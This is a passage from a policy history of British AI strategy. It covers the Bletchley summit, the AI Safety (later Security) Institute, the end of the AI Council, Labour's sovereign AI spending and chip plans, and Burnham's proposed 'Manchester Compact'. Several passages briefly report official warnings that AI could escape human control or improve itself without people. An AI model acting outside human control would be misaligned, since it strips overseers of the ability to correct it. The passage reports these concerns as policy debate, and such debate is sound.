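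The Taskforce applied a cheaper version of this idea, seeking influence through expertise and access to models instead of ownership. It is unknown whether ministers took the idea from the essay, but Hogarth had an ally close to them in Matt Clifford, who advised Sunak and Donelan on setting up the Taskforce. Clifford had called the essay "a must read" in his newsletter, *Thoughts in Between*, when it came out.

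Camrose said the new institute would evaluate frontier models, conduct and support basic safety research, and exchange information at home and abroad. Ministers promised it about £400 million by the end of the decade. Camrose told the Lords that the money would go "principally on people", but ten days later he wrote to them that 86.6% of the £35.5 million budget for 2023–24 was capital. The two statements may be compatible, because government accounts can treat research as capital spending.

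### What governments agreed at Bletchley Park

Sunak held the AI Safety Summit on 1–2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. The EU and twenty-eight countries, including the US and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through deliberate misuse or because people lost control of them. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop their own policies in response. The declaration contains no binding rules and sets no level of danger at which anyone must stop developing a model.

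The arrangements for testing had more practical effect. Camrose told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the largest AI companies had agreed to hand over their safety plans and models for evaluation. Most were American, one was the French company Mistral, and none was Chinese. If a company refused and had broken no existing rule, its refusal would only be "a piece of evidence" in favour of regulating. Lizzie Greenhalgh, the official in charge of AI regulation, defended the voluntary approach because it let the institute start work immediately instead of waiting for a law. That speed was an advantage in 2023, but the voluntary approach left the institute dependent on the companies it was supposed to check.

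Governments also asked Bengio to lead an international report on the science of AI safety, with support from the new institute, and arranged another summit in South Korea. Sixteen companies promised at that summit, in May 2024, to publish frameworks for managing severe risks.

### Where the summit came from

The declaration somewhat resembles the strategy. In 2021 ministers said they took the risk of "non-aligned" AGI seriously and distinguished it from misuse. The signatories at Bletchley also distinguished misuse from failures of "alignment with human intent". One could therefore see the summit as the government acting on a concern it had held for two years.

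The best testimony for some continuity is Greenhalgh's statement to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the AI Council and other experts had been "instrumental in driving the Government's response", including the Taskforce and the summit. The Council had also called for the strategy, which connects the strategy to both. But the committee's chair had just asked whether the government had treated the Council unfairly, which gave Greenhalgh a reason to be generous. The Council's memo of December 2022 called mainly for national capability, which fits the Taskforce better than the summit. Neither Greenhalgh nor Camrose mentioned the strategy at the hearing.

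The evidence that the summit was a new response is stronger. ChatGPT "precipitated an explosion of interest" among the public and policymakers, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *ATI response to large language models inquiry* (2023). In March 2023 thousands of people, including prominent researchers, signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic that month. Days later all three signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and on 7 June Sunak announced the summit.

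Camrose's account fits this timing. He said large language models had until recently been "something of a novelty in policy circles", and accepted that the government's emphasis had moved towards safety after March. Hogarth said he was carrying out "the Prime Minister's mandate". Ministers had promised in 2021 to assess the government's technical expertise on long-term risk. By Hogarth's description, DSIT, the responsible department, had almost no researchers who could study that risk in June 2023.

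It seems most likely that ChatGPT and the warnings made the summit possible and that Sunak's interest brought it to Britain. The strategy may have made the subject easier to raise in Whitehall, but there is no sign that its commitments led to the summit.

### The White Paper and the end of the AI Council

On 29 March 2023, a year late, the government published the White Paper on AI regulation that the strategy had promised. Ministers kept the 2022 approach almost unchanged but cut the six principles to five. The main addition was a set of central functions in DSIT to coordinate the regulators and monitor risks. These functions addressed the overlaps and gaps that officials had listed in 2021, but had far fewer resources than the AI Safety Institute. When the Lords asked for the central risk team's budget, Greenhalgh did not know it. Camrose conceded that the White Paper's tone had "stressed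 innovation perhaps at the expense of safety". He expected binding requirements at some point but gave no timetable.

On 7 July the government announced that it was disbanding the AI Council. Minutes of the AI Council (2023) show that Camrose and Chloe Smith, who was covering for Donelan, had attended its meeting of 21 June. Camrose later said that members had reached the end of their terms, and that preparing for quarterly meetings slowed his department down. Ministers would instead consult a pool of experts, including former members, when they needed to. In September they also disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

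Some people suggested at the time that the Council had failed to warn ministers about large language models. Wendy Hall, one of its members, told the Lords that the Council had written to the government in 2022, and the December memo supports her account. Camrose agreed that the suggestion was unfair and called it "unfortunate".

The Office for AI disappeared more quietly. Minutes of the AI Council (2023) for 26 April still list an official from the Office, but by November Greenhalgh and her colleagues belonged to an "AI Policy Directorate" in DSIT. Little more than two years into a ten-year plan, the government had absorbed the unit responsible for delivering it and abolished the committee meant to monitor it.

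Hall thought the strategy's priorities were "now slipping", particularly skills, adoption by industry and support for disrupted sectors, while the government went into a "tunnel of safety and security risks". Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, replied that the work remained balanced even if the rhetoric had changed, and officials were still funding fellowships and a programme to help businesses adopt AI. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee sided mostly with Hall. In February 2024 it praised the summit but asked ministers to "rebalance towards the ambitions set out in the National AI Strategy" and to publish more prominent reports on its progress.

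## Sovereign AI under Labour, July 2024 to December 2026

When Labour won the general election of July 2024, the National AI Strategy still had seven years to run. Keir Starmer's ministers asked for a new plan, but never withdrew the strategy, declared it complete or accounted for its remaining commitments. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, chose Matt Clifford to write the new plan. Clifford had helped Starmer's Conservative predecessor, Rishi Sunak, to set up the Foundation Model Taskforce.

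In August 2024, before the plan was ready, ministers shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced: £800 million for the exascale machine in Edinburgh and £500 million for the AI Research Resource. They said that their predecessors had promised the money without budgeting for it. Edinburgh University had already spent £31 million on a building for the exascale machine.

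In June 2025 Rachel Reeves, the chancellor, revived the Edinburgh project with £750 million. The Future of Compute Review had called for an exascale computer to be finished by 2026, but in June 2026 ministers were still about to launch the tender, according to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*.

### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

Starmer published Clifford's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* on 13 January 2025 and committed the government to its 50 recommendations. The plan's three parts cover the foundations of AI (computing, data and skills), adoption, and "homegrown" AI. Governance had been one of the 2021 strategy's three pillars, but the plan treats it as a topic within the foundations.

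Clifford wanted the government to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030. He also proposed AI Growth Zones, where data centres would get planning approval and electricity more easily, and a unit to build up "sovereign" AI. Ministers later gave this unit up to £500 million and appointed the venture capitalist James Wise to chair it.

A year later, in DSIT's progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), ministers counted 38 of the 50 actions as met. They had designated five Growth Zones, in Oxfordshire, North Wales, South Wales, Lanarkshire and the North East of England, and credited them with £28.2 billion of investment. In July 2025 they had also switched on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. Sunak's government had commissioned it in 2023, and the cuts had not affected it.

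Isambard-AI accounts for most of the growth in public computing so far. The UK government's progress summary, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), puts AI compute capacity at 2 exaFLOPs in 2024 and 21 in 2025, with a target of 420 for 2030. These figures count the low-precision calculations that AI uses. Exascale is defined as one exaFLOP of high-precision calculations, and Isambard-AI reaches only about a quarter of that. The 2030 target is exactly twenty times the 2025 figure, so the baseline seems to include Isambard-AI. DSIT nevertheless presented the machine's launch as progress towards the twentyfold increase, nearly all of which was still to come.

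The count of 38 also needs to be read with care, because an action could count as met once ministers had designated a zone or set up a unit. DSIT itself listed "bringing AI Growth Zones from designation to delivery" among the tasks ahead. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) noted that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. Still, Labour published a progress report and a public dashboard, which is more than the Conservatives published after their single Action Plan of 2022.

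### What ministers mean by sovereign AI

In December 2025 Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, what sovereign AI capability was, how much of it Britain had and how the government would measure it. Kendall (2025) replied that it meant equipping Britain to lead the world in AI and listed what the government was spending, but she gave no assessment of Britain's capability and no way to measure it. She also confused leadership with sovereignty, since a country can lead in AI research while depending on foreign chips and models.

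Onwurah returned to the subject in a Commons debate on 10 March 2026, *Technology Sovereignty* (Onwurah, 2026). She mocked a definition of sovereignty that the House of Commons Library had taken from a consultancy, the capacity to make "intelligent, informed choices" about one's digital future. By that definition, she said, choosing between Amazon and Microsoft for a data centre would count as sovereignty. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat on her committee, suggested the much stricter test that a foreign power could not switch the technology off.

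Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defined sovereignty in the same debate as "strategic leverage", enough to guarantee access to critical inputs and protect the country's economic and security goals. He described a ladder. A country first obtains enough of the inputs, such as chips. It then buys from several suppliers so that it can bargain, and finally it builds the critical parts itself. He named four early priorities:

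- chips for inference, the everyday running of models that companies have already trained;
- new designs for AI models;
- AI for science;
- "embodied" AI, which controls vehicles and robots.

Narayan's version is more useful than Kendall's because people could check which rung Britain has reached for each input. But a data centre full of American chips is enough to reach the bottom rung, even though it fails Wrigley's test. When Onwurah asked whether a large language model needed to be British, Narayan said there was no "binary answer" and that Britain might need to develop some small models, or versions distilled from larger ones.

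Kendall (2026) explained sovereignty more fully that April in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*. She said it meant reducing "over dependencies" in the areas that matter most, and that Britain would get leverage by making itself "an indispensable partner" in the global supply chain. She was now talking about control, which she had not mentioned in her letter.

### Owning, renting or specialising

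The case for British models and chips became much easier to make in 2026, when the Trump administration cut off access to Fable, a model made by the American company Anthropic. *UK Sovereign AI*, a guest article published by the University of Bristol, reported that British firms had already started building on a frontier model when they lost it overnight. It concluded that if Britain rents its AI from abroad, "someone else holds the off switch". MLex's *AI sector in UK needs sovereign strategy to avoid tech cutoff* (2026) reported that the Commons science committee drew the same lesson in July. Onwurah had pointed out in March that American export rules let Washington restrict advanced chips and AI software, and that other laws can compel American companies to hand over data they hold in Britain.

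However, owning a model would remove only one of these switches. A British model would still need advanced chips, which the US can also restrict. Training a frontier model is also hard to organise. Improve the News' *UK Invests £1.1B on Sovereign AI at London Tech Week* quotes critics who doubted that Lumen Sovereign, a planned British frontier model, could be ready by the end of 2026. At the time, the project rested on memoranda instead of contracts.

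People who prefer to rely on American partners argue that hospitals, companies and researchers need the best system available now. A weaker British substitute would put them at a disadvantage every day, while an American cut-off might never come or might not last. Kendall accepted much of this. She promised to keep using the best technology and welcoming foreign investment, and stood by Britain's technology agreement with the US. NVIDIA's *‘AI Maker, Not an AI Taker’* even describes the company as helping Britain to build "sovereign compute infrastructure", though NVIDIA sells the chips and so has an obvious interest in calling it "sovereign". The loss of Fable weakened this position most, because the position assumed that an ally would remain a reliable supplier.

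Labour's stated preference was to specialise. In DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), ministers said they would not try to "replicate every part of global supply chains". They argued that the market was moving from general-purpose processors towards chips for particular tasks, which gave new firms an opening, and that Britain was already strong in chip design. Kendall calculated that 5% of a trillion-dollar chip market would bring in $50 billion. Kyle had begun making the case a year earlier in *Peter Kyle's Mansion House speech 2025* (Kyle, 2025), where he recalled that Soviet officials had ordered engineers to copy an American microchip exactly, and fell further behind because the original kept improving.

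Specialising is the cheapest way to acquire something other countries need. It gives Britain leverage only if the specialist companies stay under British control and a British government would withhold their products from an ally. Arm, the chip designer that ministers cite most often, has its headquarters in Cambridge, but the Japanese company SoftBank bought it in 2016 and kept most of the shares when it listed Arm in New York in 2023.

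Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) recommends open-source work with European and Commonwealth partners instead of "rickety national silos". Dozens of countries have the same needs and worries, so they could share the cost. No single government could then switch off the software, because everyone would be free to copy it, but the countries would all still need to obtain chips.

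### The spending of 2026

Kendall launched the Sovereign AI Fund in April 2026 as the unit's investment arm. Its early investments included Ineffable Intelligence, a company founded by David Silver, one of DeepMind's leading scientists.

A larger package followed at London Tech Week on 8 June. Starmer (2026), in *Prime Minister’s speech at London Tech Week 2026*, announced a strategy for sovereign compute, including about £400 million for specialist AI chips. This was part of the £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan:

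| Item | Sum |
|---|---|
| National AI supercomputer, due in 2030, including the £400 million for chips | £750 million |
| Chip development and testing | £120 million |
| Skills | £80 million |
| Investment fund run by Playground Global, a Silicon Valley firm | Up to £150 million |
| Research on hardware security | £18 million |

The AI supercomputer is separate from the Edinburgh machine, which also has a budget of £750 million but will specialise in high-precision modelling, such as climate simulation. Some of the package was not new. Ministers had already promised £100 million of the chip purchases in November 2025, and only £45 million of the skills funding was additional.

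The most original part is a £150 million "advance market commitment", a government promise to buy inference chips that beat the best existing ones on agreed specifications. This gives start-ups a customer before they have a finished product. Graphcore, a Bristol chip company, had asked Sunak's government in 2023 to spend some of its computing budget on British chips. Ministers took up the idea three years later, after Graphcore's owners had sold the company to a foreign buyer.

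Andy Burnham replaced Starmer that summer. Shortly before Burnham took over, Manthorpe reported in a newsletter article, *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, that AI was "not a priority" for him. Burnham's team thought the government was getting a lot right, and wanted to use AI to improve public services and spread growth beyond London. They also hoped to reduce dependence on the US, but had not decided how.

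On 28 September companies including BT, Leonardo and HPE wrote to Burnham asking for more than £20 billion over five years for computing, data centres, energy and procurement. They wanted the government to treat AI as "strategic national infrastructure", back British models in fields such as defence and science, and ensure that critical services never depend on a single model. They also requested a cross-party ten-year strategy, although Britain was only halfway through the ten-year strategy it had adopted in 2021. Koopman (2026), in *'Resilience or reliance'*, reported that Cosine, a British AI lab, had coordinated the letter. Many of the signatories could expect to win contracts from such a programme, and several, including HPE and Leonardo, are foreign.

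The Budget package that John Healey, Burnham's chancellor, announced on 24 October was far smaller. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists an extra £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, while the companies had asked for about £4 billion a year. Protection against AI-enabled threats received more, with £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £165 million for a programme on biological threats, including a £100 million laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic will give that laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. In the same announcement, Narayan said Britain could not "afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas".

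### The AI Security Institute and the missing AI bill

Kyle had renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He wanted it to focus on serious threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The money that came with the change may have mattered more than the new name. Ministers gave the institute £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review, and by January 2026 it had more than 100 researchers and had tested 30 frontier models. According to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), its annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart.

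When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model could find previously unknown security flaws, the institute tested the model and confirmed that it could. Other governments could then use an assessment independent of the company selling the model, which is what Hogarth had meant by "state capacity" in 2023.

Its legal position has barely changed since then. Labour promised in 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models but had introduced no bill by September 2026 (Heaton, 2026, *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose*). Ministers had meanwhile returned to the view of their Conservative predecessors. In February 2026, Narayan told Parliament that nearly all AI should be regulated where people use it (Hansard, 2026). When peers pressed for an AI bill in June, the government pointed to a bill on regulating for growth (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

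Two parliamentary committees rejected this approach in the autumn. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a general AI law and a single regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). It wanted protections to cover the whole supply chain, from development to use, with the strictest rules for the riskiest systems. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, highlighted the committee's proposals to place duties on AI developers as well as users, and to ban systems that infer people's emotions. Duties on developers would fill a gap left by the strategy's reliance on sector regulators.

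The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, deals more directly with frontier models. MPs identified ten gaps in the law. Developers had no general duty to report incidents, for example, and nobody had the power to stop a dangerous system. The government also had no statutory right of access to models, so the institute still relied on the companies' consent three years after the Bletchley summit.

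### Burnham's "Manchester Compact"

Less than two weeks later, AI had become one of Burnham's main concerns. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons committees, that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

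- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham based the warning on advice from the AI Security Institute, which believed, without being certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The strategy had called a similar danger "long term", but Burnham treated this one as near and could call on an institution able to assess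 it.

He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Lords had asked Johnson's government for one before the 2021 strategy came out.

The United States is a large obstacle to the international plan. The most advanced American developers answer to a president who wrote in September, according to ABC News, that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. The G20 works by consensus, so the US could block the compact or reduce it to general principles. Burnham is also asking other countries for reporting and independent checks that British law does not require. He promised to pass a cyber security bill covering data centres and essential services, but his statement did not include a bill on frontier models.

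### Britain's standing in late 2026

Ministers now make the 2021 claim in different words. In *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, Kendall (2026) called Britain "one of the top 3 countries for AI", and Starmer described it as the world's third largest technology economy. As with the 2021 rankings, the important measure is how far Britain is behind the leaders.

Britain is very far behind in compute. Kendall said that five companies control 70% of the world's AI compute, up from about 60% a year earlier. She had conceded in January that Britain "shouldn't try to outrun the US or China" on data centres, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?* Domestic demand also far exceeds supply. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that start-ups applied for more than 67 million hours of AI chip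 time in three months. Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips would supply about 48 million hours if they all ran for a full year.

Britain does better on investment. The leading British AI firms had raised more than £20 billion by January 2026 and were together worth over £45 billion, according to City AM's *‘Ambition and delivery are not aligned’* (2026). Starmer said that British start-ups had attracted close to half of all European technology investment so far that year. The strategy had identified a shortage of money for companies ready to expand, and there are signs that this is improving. Narayan told MPs in March that Wayve, which develops self-driving technology, had raised £1.5 billion, and that Nscale, which runs data centres, had just completed Europe's largest "series C" round. The government also counts £68 billion of investment pledged since January 2025, although pledged projects can take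 years to build and some are never built.

Britain has no frontier language model of its own. Google's researchers develop part of its Gemini family at DeepMind in London, so the country has people who can do such work, but an American company owns the result. The other companies that the strategy praised have also changed hands or left the stock market:

| Company | Business | What happened to it |
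|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | AI research | Google bought it in 2014 |
| Graphcore | AI chips | SoftBank bought it in July 2024 |
| Darktrace | Cyber security | Thoma Bravo, an American private equity firm, bought it in October 2024 |
| BenevolentAI | Drug discovery | It left the Amsterdam stock exchange in 2025 and merged into a private Luxembourg company |

These companies can still benefit Britain under foreign ownership. DeepMind employs many researchers in London, and some, like Silver, go on to found British firms. Darktrace's shareholders received about $5.3 billion, some of which they may have reinvested in other start-ups. Graphcore's sale is more worrying, because the company reportedly sold for less than its investors had put in, just as demand for AI chips was soaring. The government could have intervened in both 2024 takeovers under the National Security and Investment Act, which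 the strategy had cited as a safeguard, but it let them go ahead.

Manthorpe's description of Britain as "the leading middle power for AI" fits this evidence better than "superpower". The country has excellent researchers, a strong market for start-ups and probably the best-funded public body for testing frontier models. But it depends on foreign companies for those models and most of the chips that run them, and in 2026 it learned that an ally could cut off its access.
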